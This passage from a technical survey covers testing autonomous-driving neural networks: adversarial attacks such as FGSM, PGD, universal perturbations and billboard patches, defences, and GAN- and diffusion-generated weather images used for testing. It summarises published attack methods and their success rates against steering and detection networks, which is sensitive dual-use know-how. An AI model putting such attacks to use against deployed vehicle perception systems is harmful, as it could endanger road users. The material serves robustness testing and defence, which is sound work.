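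Calculating a gradient requires access to the network's weights, which researchers call white-box access. A tester who can see only the outputs can estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time and rerunning the network. A colour image of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152 values, so a single estimate takes about that many runs. To avoid this, testers usually build the adversarial example on a substitute network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target.

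Engineers who test their own network have access to its weights. Limited access matters more when they test a closed component bought from a supplier, or when they want to know what an outsider could do.

### DeepXplore: networks as each other's oracle

*DeepXplore*, the 2017 paper that introduced neuron coverage, uses gradients to find images on which several networks disagree, so it needs no labels. Software testers call this differential testing and have long applied it to compilers. If two compilers turn the same program into code that behaves differently, at least one of them probably has a bug.

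The search starts from a seed image that all the networks put in the same class, c. It picks one network, j, at random and changes the image in small gradient steps to increase

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ × Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ × fₙ(x)

Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c. The first term keeps the other networks at their original prediction, while the second pushes network j away from that prediction. The third raises the output of a neuron n that no test image has yet activated. The factors λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms.

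Suppose three networks give the class "car" probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, and the search picks the third. With λ₁ = 1 and the neuron term left out, the objective is 0.90 + 0.80 − 0.85 = 0.85. Several steps later the probabilities are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.30, and the objective has risen to 1.30. The third network now gives another class a higher probability, so the search saves the image and moves on to the next one.

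DeepXplore allows visible changes but restricts their type. One setting brightens or darkens the whole image evenly, so the search chooses only between brightening and darkening at each step. Another alters one small rectangle, to imitate something blocking the camera. The last adds several tiny black rectangles, to imitate dirt on the lens.

The driving experiment used three steering networks, all variants of NVIDIA's DAVE-2 design, trained on the Udacity drives. From 2,000 seed images, the search found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 disagreements for the three networks. Finding the first disagreement took about half a second on a laptop. In one example, a network steered left for a bend, but right, towards the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker.

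These counts are hard to interpret because the paper defines its objective for classes and doesn't state how many degrees apart two steering networks' outputs must be to count as a disagreement. Some of the disagreements may be between two safe angles.

The method also misses any mistake that all the networks share. The DeepXplore paper considers such mistakes unlikely because developers usually build their networks independently. Its own steering networks are less independent, since they share a basic design and were trained on the same recordings. The search may also find nothing if the networks are too similar. When the training sets of two digit classifiers differed by only one image out of 60,000, the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps.

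A disagreement between networks doesn't show which one is wrong. DeepXplore can label the image by majority vote, and retraining on images labelled this way raised the accuracy of three digit classifiers by 1 to 3 percentage points more than retraining on random or ordinary adversarial images did.

### Five attacks on three steering networks

Deng and colleagues asked whether attacks designed for classifiers also work on steering networks. They trained three networks on 33,805 Udacity frames and tested them on the contest's test drive. The networks were Epoch (34 million parameters), the contest entry that DeepTest also used; DAVE-2 (6 million); and VGG16 (68 million), an image classifier that the team adapted for steering. All three had RMSEs between 0.091 and 0.106, compared with 0.207 for always steering straight ahead.

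The table gives the share of images on which each attack moved the output by more than 0.3, with full access to the network.

| Attack | How it makes the perturbation | Epoch | DAVE-2 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT-FGSM | Five gradient sign steps | 59.2% | 31.8% | 16.2% |
| Opt | An optimiser seeks a small change that shifts the angle | 91.2% | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| Opt_uni | The same, with one pattern for all images | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
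| AdvGAN | A generative network makes a pattern for each image | 100% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| AdvGAN_uni | A generative network makes one pattern for all images | 99.8% | 96.4% | 96.3% |

The attacks had different perturbation budgets, so their results in the table aren't a fair ranking. IT-FGSM used an ε of 0.01, while AdvGAN could change each pixel by up to 0.3, almost a third of the full range.

Deng and colleagues suggest that more complex networks are safer, because VGG16 resisted IT-FGSM best. But DAVE-2, the smallest network, resisted it better than Epoch, which has five times as many parameters. No network resisted the other four attacks well.

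Success fell sharply without access to the target network. When the team made perturbations on one network and applied them to another, about 4% succeeded on average. The highest rate was 30%, for a universal pattern made on VGG16 and applied to DAVE-2. This conflicts with earlier results for classifiers, where adversarial examples often transfer. Deng and colleagues suggest that steering networks may fit the same data in more varied ways. The threshold may also lower the measured rate, because a transferred pattern that shifts the angle by 0.2 counts as a failure. Low transfer would help DeepXplore, which finds errors by comparing networks and so needs them to fail on different images.

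None of the four defences stopped all five attacks:

- **Adversarial training** adds adversarial examples to the training data. It cut the success of IT-FGSM on Epoch from 59.2% to 39.3%, but Opt_uni still succeeded at least 99.9% of the time against every retrained network.
- **Defensive distillation** trains a second network on the outputs and internal values of the first. It reduced the success of IT-FGSM and Opt, but not of the others.
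- **Hardware monitoring** looks for the extra computation that an attack needs. On Epoch, IT-FGSM and Opt raised the use of graphics memory by about 50%. The universal patterns added almost nothing, since the attacker calculates them in advance.
- **Feature squeezing** simplifies the image and checks whether the output changes. At the best setting it detected 78% of the adversarial images and wrongly flagged 5% of the normal ones.

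At the Udacity rate of 20 frames per second, wrongly flagging 5% of frames produces one false warning per second. A stricter setting caught almost all the attacks but flagged 40% of normal images.

Adversarial training may have performed poorly partly because the team retrained each network on a dataset with adversarial examples already added. Goodfellow and colleagues instead generated new examples against the current version of the network throughout training, and cut a digit classifier's error on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

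### DeepBillboard

A wrong steering angle on one frame may do little harm if the network corrects it on the next. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for a single billboard image that would mislead a steering network on every frame as a car drove past. Their search adds up the steering errors over all frames and changes the image to increase the total. The image is a universal perturbation confined to a patch, and it is harder to find because the patch grows and changes shape as the car approaches.

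They first inserted the billboards digitally into seven recorded scenes of 20 to 80 frames each, and tested three versions of NVIDIA's DAVE network and a fourth network, Epoch. The average deviation reached 41.93° in the worst case. One DAVE version deviated by more than 16.7° on average in every scene. Another was the least affected overall, deviating by between 0.44° and 25.01°. Its developers had cropped its training images to the road surface, which made it less likely to respond to objects beside the road.

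That difference is useful to an engineer even if nobody puts up such a billboard. A billboard doesn't affect the correct steering angle, so a network that responds strongly to one is relying on the wrong part of the image.

The team then placed a real billboard beside a campus road and filmed it from a passing car in sunny, cloudy and dusk conditions. The networks' average errors on these videos ranged from 4.86° to 26.44°. A person drove the car because the team had no autonomous vehicle, so this was still an offline test.

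### Current detectors and lane networks

Recent offline tests use newer networks but many of the same attacks. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) describes a test platform with 23 digital attacks, including the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, and 10 physical ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety2Drive*, ran both of those digital attacks on three perception networks, using scenes from the CARLA simulator. YOLOv5 detects objects in camera images, PointPillars detects them in lidar data, and CLRNet finds lane markings. There were eight types of scene, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian suddenly crossing, with ten variations of each. The detectors' scores are average precision for cars and CLRNet's is accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the averages of the eight scene scores:

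| Network | No attack | PGD | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| PointPillars | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| CLRNet | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

The paper's own averages for YOLOv5 under attack are lower, at 0.471 and 0.301, but they don't match its scene scores.

The effects of the attacks varied widely between scenes, which the averages do not show. Under PGD, PointPillars fell from 0.905 to 0.055 when a car cut in, but only from 0.805 to 0.785 in a left turn. CLRNet lost little accuracy in most scenes, but the fast gradient sign method reduced it from 0.909 to 0.316 in a left turn.

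The single-step method degraded YOLOv5 and CLRNet more than PGD did, which is odd because a well-tuned PGD search should do at least as well as a single step with the same budget. *Safety2Drive* doesn't state the budgets in its main text, so they may have differed, or the PGD search may have stopped too early. Either way, the PGD scores probably understate how badly these networks can fail.

Li and colleagues also tested YOLOv5 with patches and with camouflage patterns on simulated objects. Its average score fell to 0.72 with the patches and 0.74 with the camouflage. The patches lowered the score most with an oncoming car, from 0.839 to 0.381, and had no effect in a right turn. The camouflage had almost no effect with the oncoming car but halved the score in the right turn.

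Recent work on end-to-end models has largely moved to closed-loop testing. *Safety2Drive* reports only closed-loop driving scores for its four complete driving systems and does not attack them. In 2026, Sahu and colleagues attacked two end-to-end models in a running simulation rather than on stored frames. They criticise earlier studies for testing one module alone and for assuming unrealistic access to the network's internals.

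### Worst case or typical case

Deng and colleagues' 98% success rates mean that, for 98% of images, a search with full access to the network found a harmful change. They don't measure how often such a change would occur on a road, where it would almost never arise by chance. In the 128 × 128 example, random changes typically shift the angle by 0.06°, so a shift of 7.5° would be more than 100 times the typical size.

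Goodfellow and colleagues accept that adversarial examples are rare in nature, describing them as points that "do not have high probability in the data distribution". They also found that training a network on images with random noise gave it almost no protection, as it still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial images.

Supporters of worst-case testing make two main arguments. The first is that, for security, a harmful change's natural frequency is irrelevant because an attacker chooses it. The second, which Mądry and colleagues make, is that a worst-case result can give a guarantee. If the error stays small for every change in the set S of allowed changes, then none of them can fool the network, whether they come from an attacker or a faulty sensor.

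In practice an attack can't provide that guarantee. A successful search proves that a harmful change exists, but if the search fails, a better one might still find such a change, as the odd PGD results in *Safety2Drive* suggest.

A guarantee would also cover only the changes in S, and real weather usually falls outside S. In *Safety2Drive*, Li and colleagues tested YOLOv5 on six scenes with both adversarial attacks and ordinary corruptions. Its average score was 0.86 on clean images, 0.61 under PGD, 0.37 under the fast gradient sign method, and 0.20 with simulated snow at the middle of five severity levels. The snow was not designed to fool the network, but it changed the images far more than a faint adversarial pattern does.

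Zhou and colleagues make a related objection, that most digital perturbations may never occur in the physical world. Their billboard is a partial answer, since someone could put one up. But someone would have to choose to do so, and the average error of 26° doesn't measure how likely that is.

The choice between adversarial and corruption tests therefore depends largely on whether the tester expects an attacker. Worst-case tests suit a security review if the access and budget match what an attacker could really have. Corruption tests are better suited to estimating how often a car will fail in ordinary traffic, though they too need data on how often each condition occurs. Adversarial tests can still help there by exposing a network that relies on roadside objects.

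The choice of S, the set of allowed perturbations, remains the weak point for driving. Mądry and colleagues used a simple limit on how much each pixel can change, and called for broader measures of similarity between images. A more useful set for a driving network would include the changes caused by wet roads, low sun and fresh snow, which affect nearly every pixel but leave the road where it is.

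## Test images made by GANs and diffusion models

Fresh snow changes the look of a road, a tree and the sky in different ways, and no simple rule reproduces all of these changes. A generative network can learn them from photographs of real snow and then apply them to a sunny frame that already has a steering label. Testers have mainly used GANs and, more recently, diffusion models for this.

### Two networks in competition

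A GAN consists of a generator G, which makes images, and a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. The two networks train on the same objective, but in opposite directions:

average over real images of log D(x) + average over generated images of log(1 − D(G(z)))

Here x is a real photograph and z is the generator's input. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this value and the generator to lower it.

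Suppose the discriminator gives a real photograph of snow a probability of 0.9 of being real and a generated one 0.2. With natural logarithms, the value is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If the generator improves and its next image gets 0.6, the value falls to log 0.9 + log 0.4, or about −1.02. If the discriminator can no longer distinguish real from generated images, it gives both 0.5, and the value is about −1.39.

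Training alternates between the two networks. One step updates the discriminator while the generator stays fixed, and the next does the reverse.

### Translating without pairs

A generator that turns a sunny photograph into a snowy one needs input derived from the sunny photograph. The easiest way to train it would be with pairs of images showing the same street frame in sun and in snow. Nobody has such pairs, because a second drive along the same road in winter would record different traffic from a slightly different position in the lane. Testers therefore have to train on two separate collections, one of sunny frames and one of snowy frames from other roads.

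*Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks* (Liu, Breuel and Kautz, 2017) explains that two collections are not enough by themselves, because infinitely many ways of matching sunny images to snowy ones are consistent with them. Suppose half the images in each collection show a left bend and half show a right bend. A translator could turn every sunny left bend into a snowy right bend, and every right bend into a left one. Every steering label would then be wrong, but the discriminator could not detect the error because the output would still look like real snow and contain the right mix of bends.

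CycleGAN, published in 2017, adds a requirement called cycle consistency. It trains one translator from sunny to snowy, F₁₂, and another from snowy to sunny, F₂₁. An image that goes through both should come back unchanged. The cycle-consistency loss measures how far it is from doing so:

average of |F₂₁(F₁₂(x₁)) − x₁| + average of |F₁₂(F₂₁(x₂)) − x₂|

where x₁ is a sunny image and x₂ a snowy one. If a pixel with a brightness of 0.60 comes back as 0.55, it contributes 0.05. Training minimises this loss together with a GAN objective for each direction. The loss penalises a translator that turns every sunny frame into the same snowy scene, because the return translator could not recover the original. It does not rule out the swapped bends, though. If both translators swap left and right, every image comes back intact and the loss is zero.

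UNIT, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, makes a stronger assumption. It assumes that a sunny image and its snowy counterpart correspond to the same latent code, a compact list of numbers that describes the scene. UNIT has an encoder, a generator and a discriminator for each kind of weather. The sunny encoder E₁ converts a sunny photograph into a code, and the snowy generator G₂ converts the code into a snowy photograph:

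F₁₂(x₁) = G₂(E₁(x₁))

UNIT's two encoders share the weights of their last layers, and its two generators share the weights of their first layers. This encourages the network to use the same codes for both kinds of weather. Liu and colleagues explain that the shared layers determine which pixels a car or a tree occupies, and the separate layers then color the tree lush green for sunshine or dark green for rain.

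UNIT's training combines several goals. Each encoder-generator pair must reproduce images from its own kind of weather, translated images must be hard for the discriminator to distinguish from real ones, and an image translated to the other kind of weather and back must match the original. Differences between an original and its reconstruction have a weight of 100, compared with 10 for the GAN objective, so training puts a strong emphasis on preserving the image.

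Liu and colleagues show that a shared code implies cycle consistency, but that the reverse does not hold. They acknowledge that sharing weights does not guarantee a shared code, and rely on adversarial training to bring the codes together. UNIT is therefore less likely to move the road than a translator trained with the GAN objective alone, but it still can. *An Introduction to Image Synthesis with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) points out that the original paper did not compare UNIT with CycleGAN, so it did not show that UNIT works better.

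### Snow and rain for the Udacity networks

Zhang and colleagues used UNIT to build DeepRoad because they considered DeepTest's weather effects unrealistic. DeepTest drew lines over a sharp picture to represent rain, but real rain also wets the camera and blurs the view.

They first took 1,000 frames from each of two YouTube videos, a 29-minute one of heavy snow and a 69-minute one of hard rain. They skipped nearly identical frames and removed by hand those that showed moving wipers. The snow video showed one morning's drive in Greenville, North Carolina, and the rain video was called "Rain on a car roof 1 hour asmr". UNIT therefore learned what only one snowfall and one rainstorm looked like.

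The sunny images came from two Udacity recordings with 20,826 frames in total. The team trained UNIT on the sunny and bad-weather frames, then used it to translate the Udacity recordings into snow and rain. They judged the results by eye and found that the trees and the road kept their shape. In one dark scene, UNIT added light on the snow in front of the car.

They then ran three steering networks on each original frame and its translated version, and counted the frame as inconsistent for a network if its two steering angles differed by more than a tolerance. The table gives the number of inconsistent frames at four tolerances.

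| Weather | Network | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

If the team tested all 20,826 frames, Autumn was inconsistent on 56% of them in snow at the 10° tolerance, Chauffeur on 23% and Rwightman on 1.6%.

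Like λ in DeepTest, the tolerance strongly affects the number of failures counted. Chauffeur fails fewer than half as many snowy frames at 20° as at 10°. Rwightman appears to cope worse with rain than with snow at 10°, but the order reverses at 20°.

Even the lowest tolerance allows a large error. *DeepBillboard* estimates that an error of 10° puts a car travelling at 40 miles per hour about 62 centimetres off course in 0.2 seconds. Many of these inconsistencies would be dangerous if they lasted, and the counts leave out smaller errors that could also matter.

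In rain, Autumn has 5,279 inconsistent frames at every tolerance, so its output shifted by more than 40° on each of them, although its average error on ordinary frames was under 1°. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. The test itself may also be a cause, because Autumn steers by the apparent motion between frames and UNIT translates each frame separately. If the generated rain or snow changes from one frame to the next, Autumn may receive motion that no real camera would record.

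Rwightman was the most consistent network, although it ranked below Autumn and Chauffeur in the Udacity contest. It may not be the safest in snow, because a network can be consistently wrong. DeepRoad's conference version adds input validation, which checks whether an image is suitable for the network, but this does not change what the consistency count measures.

### Searching for the worst weather

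UNIT normally produces one snowy version of a scene, while real snow can be light or heavy, fresh or grey. According to *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), its successor MUNIT can produce several versions because it splits the latent code in two. The content code describes what images in both kinds of weather have in common, such as the shape of the road. The style code describes the weather, so changing it produces different snow on the same road.

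Li, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions*, use MUNIT in a tool called TACTIC, which looks for the styles that cause the most steering errors. For a sunny scene x₁, the translation is

(c₁, s₁) = E₁(x₁), then x₂ = G₂(c₁, s₂)

TACTIC keeps the content c₁ and tries replacing the sunny style s₁ with a snowy style s₂. It can apply s₂ to a whole set of scenes so that they all appear to have the same weather.

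A style code is a long list of numbers, none of which has a simple meaning such as "amount of rain". TACTIC therefore searches by trial and error, using a (1+1) evolution strategy. It starts with one style, makes a random variation of it, keeps whichever scores higher, and repeats.

The score rewards both the number and the variety of errors. An error is a steering angle that shifts by more than a set tolerance when the weather changes, much as in DeepRoad. To measure variety, TACTIC can use either of two finer versions of neuron coverage. The first divides the range of each neuron's outputs during training into equal sections and measures the share of sections that the test images reach. For example, if a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 10 in training and that range is divided into five sections, test outputs of 1, 3 and 3.5 reach two of them, so coverage is 40%. The second counts how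 often neurons produce outputs outside their training range, such as an output of 12 from the same neuron.

Li and colleagues tested three open-source steering networks in five types of conditions and reported that TACTIC revealed more errors, and more serious ones, than earlier methods. They assume that higher coverage brings more varied errors. Harel-Canada and colleagues' results cast doubt on that assumption for simple neuron coverage but do not settle it for these finer measures.

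A search like this may also favour bad images, because it favours any style that makes the network err, including one that hides the road. A later experiment by Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, illustrates the risk. They used TACTIC on 220 photographs of European streets to test a semantic segmentation network, which labels every pixel as road, car, building and so on.

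They scored the network by its intersection over union (IoU) for cars:

IoU = correct car pixels / (correct car pixels + false car pixels + missed car pixels)

For example, if a car covers 1,000 pixels and the network marks 900 pixels as car, 800 of them correctly, the IoU is 800 / (800 + 100 + 200), or about 0.73.

The median IoU was 0.8 to 0.9 in TACTIC's sunny, night and snowy-night images, but only 0.1 in its rain and daytime snow. The team looked at the low-scoring images and found that the translator had erased the cars, so the network could not detect them. Li and colleagues tested steering, which is a different task, so this result does not show that TACTIC's steering errors were false, but it does show why the images behind a high error count need to be checked.

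### Realistic images with a simulator's labels

DeepRoad and TACTIC change the weather in recorded scenes, but they can't move the cars or send the vehicle down another street. A simulator can do both and provides correct labels, but its images look artificial. The streets in the AirSim simulator resemble American residential areas, so they are a poor match for a network trained in European cities.

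DESIGNATE, a method by Attaoui and colleagues, combines the AirSim simulator with a GAN called Pix2PixHD. AirSim places the car at a chosen position and angle and produces a segmentation map, in which each pixel's colour indicates its class. Pix2PixHD then turns the map into a realistic street image. The network under test labels this image, and DESIGNATE compares the labels with the original map.

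Pix2PixHD needs paired training images. Cityscapes, a public dataset of European street scenes, pairs photographs with maps that give the class of each pixel. The GAN learns from these pairs to generate photographs from maps, so it does not need cycle consistency.

A genetic algorithm chooses the car's position and angle, looking for images on which the network has a low IoU and that differ from those already found. It starts with 12 settings, combines and varies the most successful ones, and repeats this for 100 generations. DESIGNATE measures how different two images are by comparing the features that an image classifier extracts from each. Counting changed pixels would be a poor measure, because turning the car slightly shifts almost every pixel.

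Attaoui and colleagues tried DESIGNATE on two segmentation tasks, one for city streets and one for the surface of Mars. On both tasks, they compared it with random settings, versions of DESIGNATE missing one of its parts, and DeepJanus, which searches for pairs of similar images where the network gets one right and the other wrong. On the city-street task, they also compared it with TACTIC. They ran each method ten times.

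They also added up to 900 images from each method to the 2,975 Cityscapes training photographs, retrained the street network, and tested it on 500 real photographs. Before retraining, its median car IoU on those 500 photographs was 0.82. Further training on the original images alone raised it to 0.84.

| Source of images | Median IoU on the test images | First-quartile IoU on the test images | Median IoU on real photographs after retraining |
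|---|---|---|---|
| DESIGNATE | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| DESIGNATE, seeking low accuracy only | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| DESIGNATE without the GAN | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| DeepJanus | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| DeepJanus with the GAN | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| TACTIC | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Random settings with the GAN | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.85 |

TACTIC's scores in the table can't include all its rain and daytime snow images, although the paper counts 1,100 images in total. Those images would make up two fifths of the total, and none of them scored above 0.36.

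The network labeled no car pixels correctly in at least a quarter of DESIGNATE's images (first-quartile column). Searching only for low accuracy lowered the median further, but the images were less varied and less useful for retraining.

The network's average IoU was 0.69 on the random images and 0.71 on real photographs, so the GAN's translation alone did not make the task much harder.

Retraining results are better evidence than the failures themselves because the retrained networks are tested on real photographs. Retraining with DESIGNATE raised the median by 0.08, of which extra training accounts for perhaps 0.02. The version without the GAN reached 0.86, so the GAN seems to contribute about 0.04. But DeepJanus's median after retraining was slightly lower with a GAN than without one, so the benefit seems to come from combining the GAN with DESIGNATE's search for varied images.

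The Mars results show that a low test score can be misleading. The team built a fairly crude simulator of the Martian surface and scored the network by its average IoU over all classes of terrain. The network's median score was 0.32 on the images DESIGNATE found without a GAN and 0.49 on those it found with one. Retraining on the simulator images, which had seemed the harder test, lowered the network's average score on real Mars images from 0.49 to 0.47, while retraining on the GAN's images raised it to 0.53. The network had probably failed on many of the simulator images because they did not look like Mars.

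Translation can also make a test too easy. *Bridging the Gap between Real world and Synthetic Images* raises the concern that translated images may be worse at revealing faults. For example, Attaoui and colleagues noticed that distant cars tended to vanish when the GAN translated an image, probably because its training images contained no cars that small. They consider such cars irrelevant to driving, which is reasonable in slow city traffic but less so on a motorway.

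DESIGNATE tries to filter out translations with missing objects. For the street images, it discards a translation if the network's IoU is more than 0.1 higher on the matching simulator image. This also removes any severe failure that appears only in the translation, even if the translation is accurate. If the network scores 0 on a translation that DESIGNATE keeps, it must have scored 0.1 or less on the simulator image.

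Pix2PixHD also limits the method to simulators that produce segmentation maps. ORBIT, an extension described in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (Attaoui and Pastore, 2025), uses CycleGAN to translate the rendered image directly.

### Diffusion models and written instructions

A GAN's generator produces an image in one pass, whereas a diffusion model takes many steps. During training, noise is gradually added to photographs, and the model learns to reverse the process. To make a new image, the model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step. A written description, such as "a street at dusk", can guide these steps so that the image matches it.

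The main advantage of public diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion is that testers don't have to train them. The models are already trained on huge collections of captioned images, so a tester can generate an image of a dust storm or a street in Tokyo by typing a few words. DeepRoad, by contrast, needed a collection of snowy frames and a newly trained UNIT before it could generate snowy scenes.

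Labels are harder to obtain when a diffusion model generates a whole street from a description, because the image comes without a steering angle or segmentation map. The WEDGE dataset contains images of 16 kinds of bad weather made with the image generator DALL-E 2. According to Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, people had to check these images by hand and correct mismatches. The alternative is to edit a labelled image without changing the road, so that the label still applies.

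Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, compared three ways of doing this with images from the Udacity driving simulator:

- **Instruction editing** gives the model the image and a command such as "change season to autumn". The model may repaint any part of the picture, including the road.
- **Inpainting** uses the simulator's own map of the road to protect those pixels. The model repaints only what lies around them.
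- **Inpainting with refinement** adds partial noise to the inpainted picture and removes it again, so that the road blends in with its new surroundings. A drawing of the original edges guides this step, but the road can still change.

They listed 52 conditions, including types of weather, seasons, times of day and cities. They left out rain and snow, the two conditions DeepRoad had used, because a driver may need to steer differently on a slippery road. For the same reason, DeepRoad's rule that the steering angle should stay the same is less certain in those conditions.

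An automatic check compared the road's shape before and after each edit and rejected the image if the two differed too much. It rejected about 48% of the instruction-edited images, 12% of the refined ones and under 1% of the inpainted ones. People who rated the accepted images found the refined ones the most realistic and the instruction-edited ones the least.

### What the diffusion tests found and cost

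Baresi and colleagues then tested four lane-keeping networks in closed loop, not offline. A failure was a collision or a departure from the lane.

The nine conditions fall into three groups, based on how much the images differed from the networks' training data. Sunny, summer and afternoon scenes were closest to the training data. Autumn, desert and winter scenes were in between, and dust storms, forests and night scenes were furthest from it. The table shows the combined failures of all four networks.

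| Strategy | Time per image | Familiar | In between | Unfamiliar | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 0.9 s | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 1.2 s | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 2.2 s | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

The total is 600 failures, compared with 31 in the weather and lighting conditions built into the simulator. Baresi and colleagues describe this as 20 times more, but that figure does not compare failure rates, because the 600 come from 27 combinations of condition and strategy for each network and the 31 come from the simulator's limited set of conditions.

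More than two thirds of the failures came from instruction editing, which produced the least realistic images. Baresi and colleagues accept that the lack of realism may have caused the networks to fail. The other two strategies together found 189 failures, which is probably a better guide to what the networks would do in a real desert or forest. Some of these failures occurred in ordinary conditions, such as a summer afternoon, that the networks should have handled.

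Retraining gave some support to the results. After further training on a mixture of original and generated images, the networks averaged 35% fewer failures in the simulator's own conditions and had up to 82% fewer in fog. This test used the same simulator, so it is weaker evidence than DESIGNATE's test on real photographs.

The main drawback of editing images with diffusion models was the added time. A 2,000-step run took 15.7 minutes without editing, 53 with inpainting, 74 with refinement and 77 with instruction editing. Instruction editing was the fastest per image, but its runs were the longest because the check rejected so many images and the model had to make them again. Diffusion models also edit each frame separately, so the background may change abruptly from one frame to the next.

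A GAN mostly solved both problems. For each condition and strategy, the team had the diffusion model edit 2,000 images and trained a CycleGAN to imitate the results. The CycleGAN edited each image in 12 milliseconds, about 100 times faster than inpainting, and a full run took 16 minutes. The CycleGAN also made the frames more consistent. However, training 36 CycleGANs beforehand took more than 150 hours of GPU time, or about four hours each.

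The team also tried the method on InterFuser, a driving system with three cameras and a lidar, in the CARLA simulator. InterFuser ran no red lights and hit no vehicles in the chosen scenarios without editing, but it ran 25 red lights and had three collisions when the camera images were edited. A run took 16.6 minutes without editing, 19.9 minutes with CycleGAN and between 2.5 and 8 hours with the diffusion models. The editing left the lidar data unchanged, so a dust storm affected only the cameras, although real dust would probably affect the lidar too.

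Other researchers use generative models to produce the whole drive as video, without a conventional simulator. Baresi and colleagues cite DriveDreamer and GAIA-1 as diffusion-based examples. They consider such models better suited to making training data than to testing, because a model that has only learned how driving looks may get the physics of a crash wrong and produce a failure that could not happen.

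### How far GANs have lost ground

Song and colleagues reviewed 91 papers, published from 2018 to 2025, that use generative AI to test driving systems. Of these, 77 date from 2023 or later. Language models appear in 33 of the papers, diffusion models in 28 and GANs in 16. None of the reviewed papers from before 2023 used a language model or a diffusion model.

These figures reflect a change in what researchers generate as well as how. Language models mostly write traffic scenarios, such as a car cutting in, for a simulator to run. They rarely replace GANs that turn sunny images into snowy ones. Many of the GANs and diffusion models in the review also generate vehicle paths or road layouts instead of camera images. Only a handful of the papers specifically target perception or object detection, while 67 test driving systems as a whole.

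The review probably also undercounts GANs in image testing. Its list of GAN models includes neither UNIT nor MUNIT, so it appears to omit DeepRoad and TACTIC. Diffusion models have a clear advantage when a tester wants a new condition without collecting photographs of it, but Baresi and colleagues still needed a GAN to translate thousands of frames quickly.

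## Whether a generated image is a fair test

An error on a generated image is evidence of a fault in the network only if the image is a plausible input and the expected answer is still correct. TACTIC's translator erased the cars from its rain and daytime snow images, so the network's failure to find them did not show a fault.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define a valid input as one that a human expert can confidently label from the task's own list. Ordinary programs often check their inputs. A square-root function, for instance, reports an error when given a negative number. But a neural network accepts any image of the right size, so an animal classifier will name an animal even when given a picture of a car. A valid input need not be realistic, since an altered photograph of a dog can look quite unreal and still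 obviously show a dog.

A valid image can still have the wrong label. Suppose a generator alters a handwritten 9 until it looks like a 4. The result is a valid digit, and a classifier that outputs "4" is right, but the test counts an error because the label is still 9. Testers call an image label-preserving if the original label still applies.

### Erased markings and invented cars

Image translators sometimes remove objects or add ones that weren't in the original image. For example, a translator might paint over the lane markings in a frame of a left-hand bend with a steering label of 5°. If the edges of the road are still visible, a driver could follow the bend, so a network that steers straight ahead has failed. If the translator has also blended the road into the verge, nobody could tell from the image where the road runs, so the network's error does not show a fault in the network.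 Real snow also hides lane markings, so a missing marking alone does not make an image invalid.

A test can also be unfair if the translator invents a car. Suppose a translator trained on snowy footage with heavy traffic adds a car to an empty lane. The original labels don't include this car, so a detector that finds it is charged with a false detection, while one that misses it is scored as correct. For a steering network, the recorded angle may now lead straight into the car.

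### When snow changes the right answer

Zhang and colleagues assume that a change of weather should hardly affect the steering angle. But a careful driver slows down in snow, and the angle needed for a bend depends on speed. Most cars tend to run wide as they go faster, so the driver has to turn the front wheels further. A standard approximation for their angle is

angle = L/R + K × v²/(gR)

Here L is the distance between the axles, R is the radius of the bend, v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and K describes how strongly the car runs wide. For a car with L = 2.7 metres and K = 3° on a bend with a radius of 100 metres, the first term is about 1.5° at any speed. The second term adds 0.85° at 60 km/h, for a total of 2.4°, but only 0.2° at 30 km/h, for a total of just under 1.8°.

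If the steering wheel turns 15 times as far as the front wheels, the driver turns it about 36° on the dry road and 26° in the snow. In a dataset that records the steering-wheel angle, a network that steered exactly like the careful driver in the snow would be almost 10° away from the label recorded in sunny weather. The smallest tolerance in DeepRoad's results is 10°. A looser tolerance would accept such differences, but it would also accept real errors of the same size.

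Braking is a harder case. *DeepTest* (2017) suggests that its techniques should readily apply to braking and acceleration, but the expected output would then have to change with the weather.

### How invalid images inflate a failure count

Suppose a network fails on a share p of valid images and a share r of invalid ones, and a share q of the test images are invalid. The tester will then record a failure rate of

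(1 − q) × p + q × r

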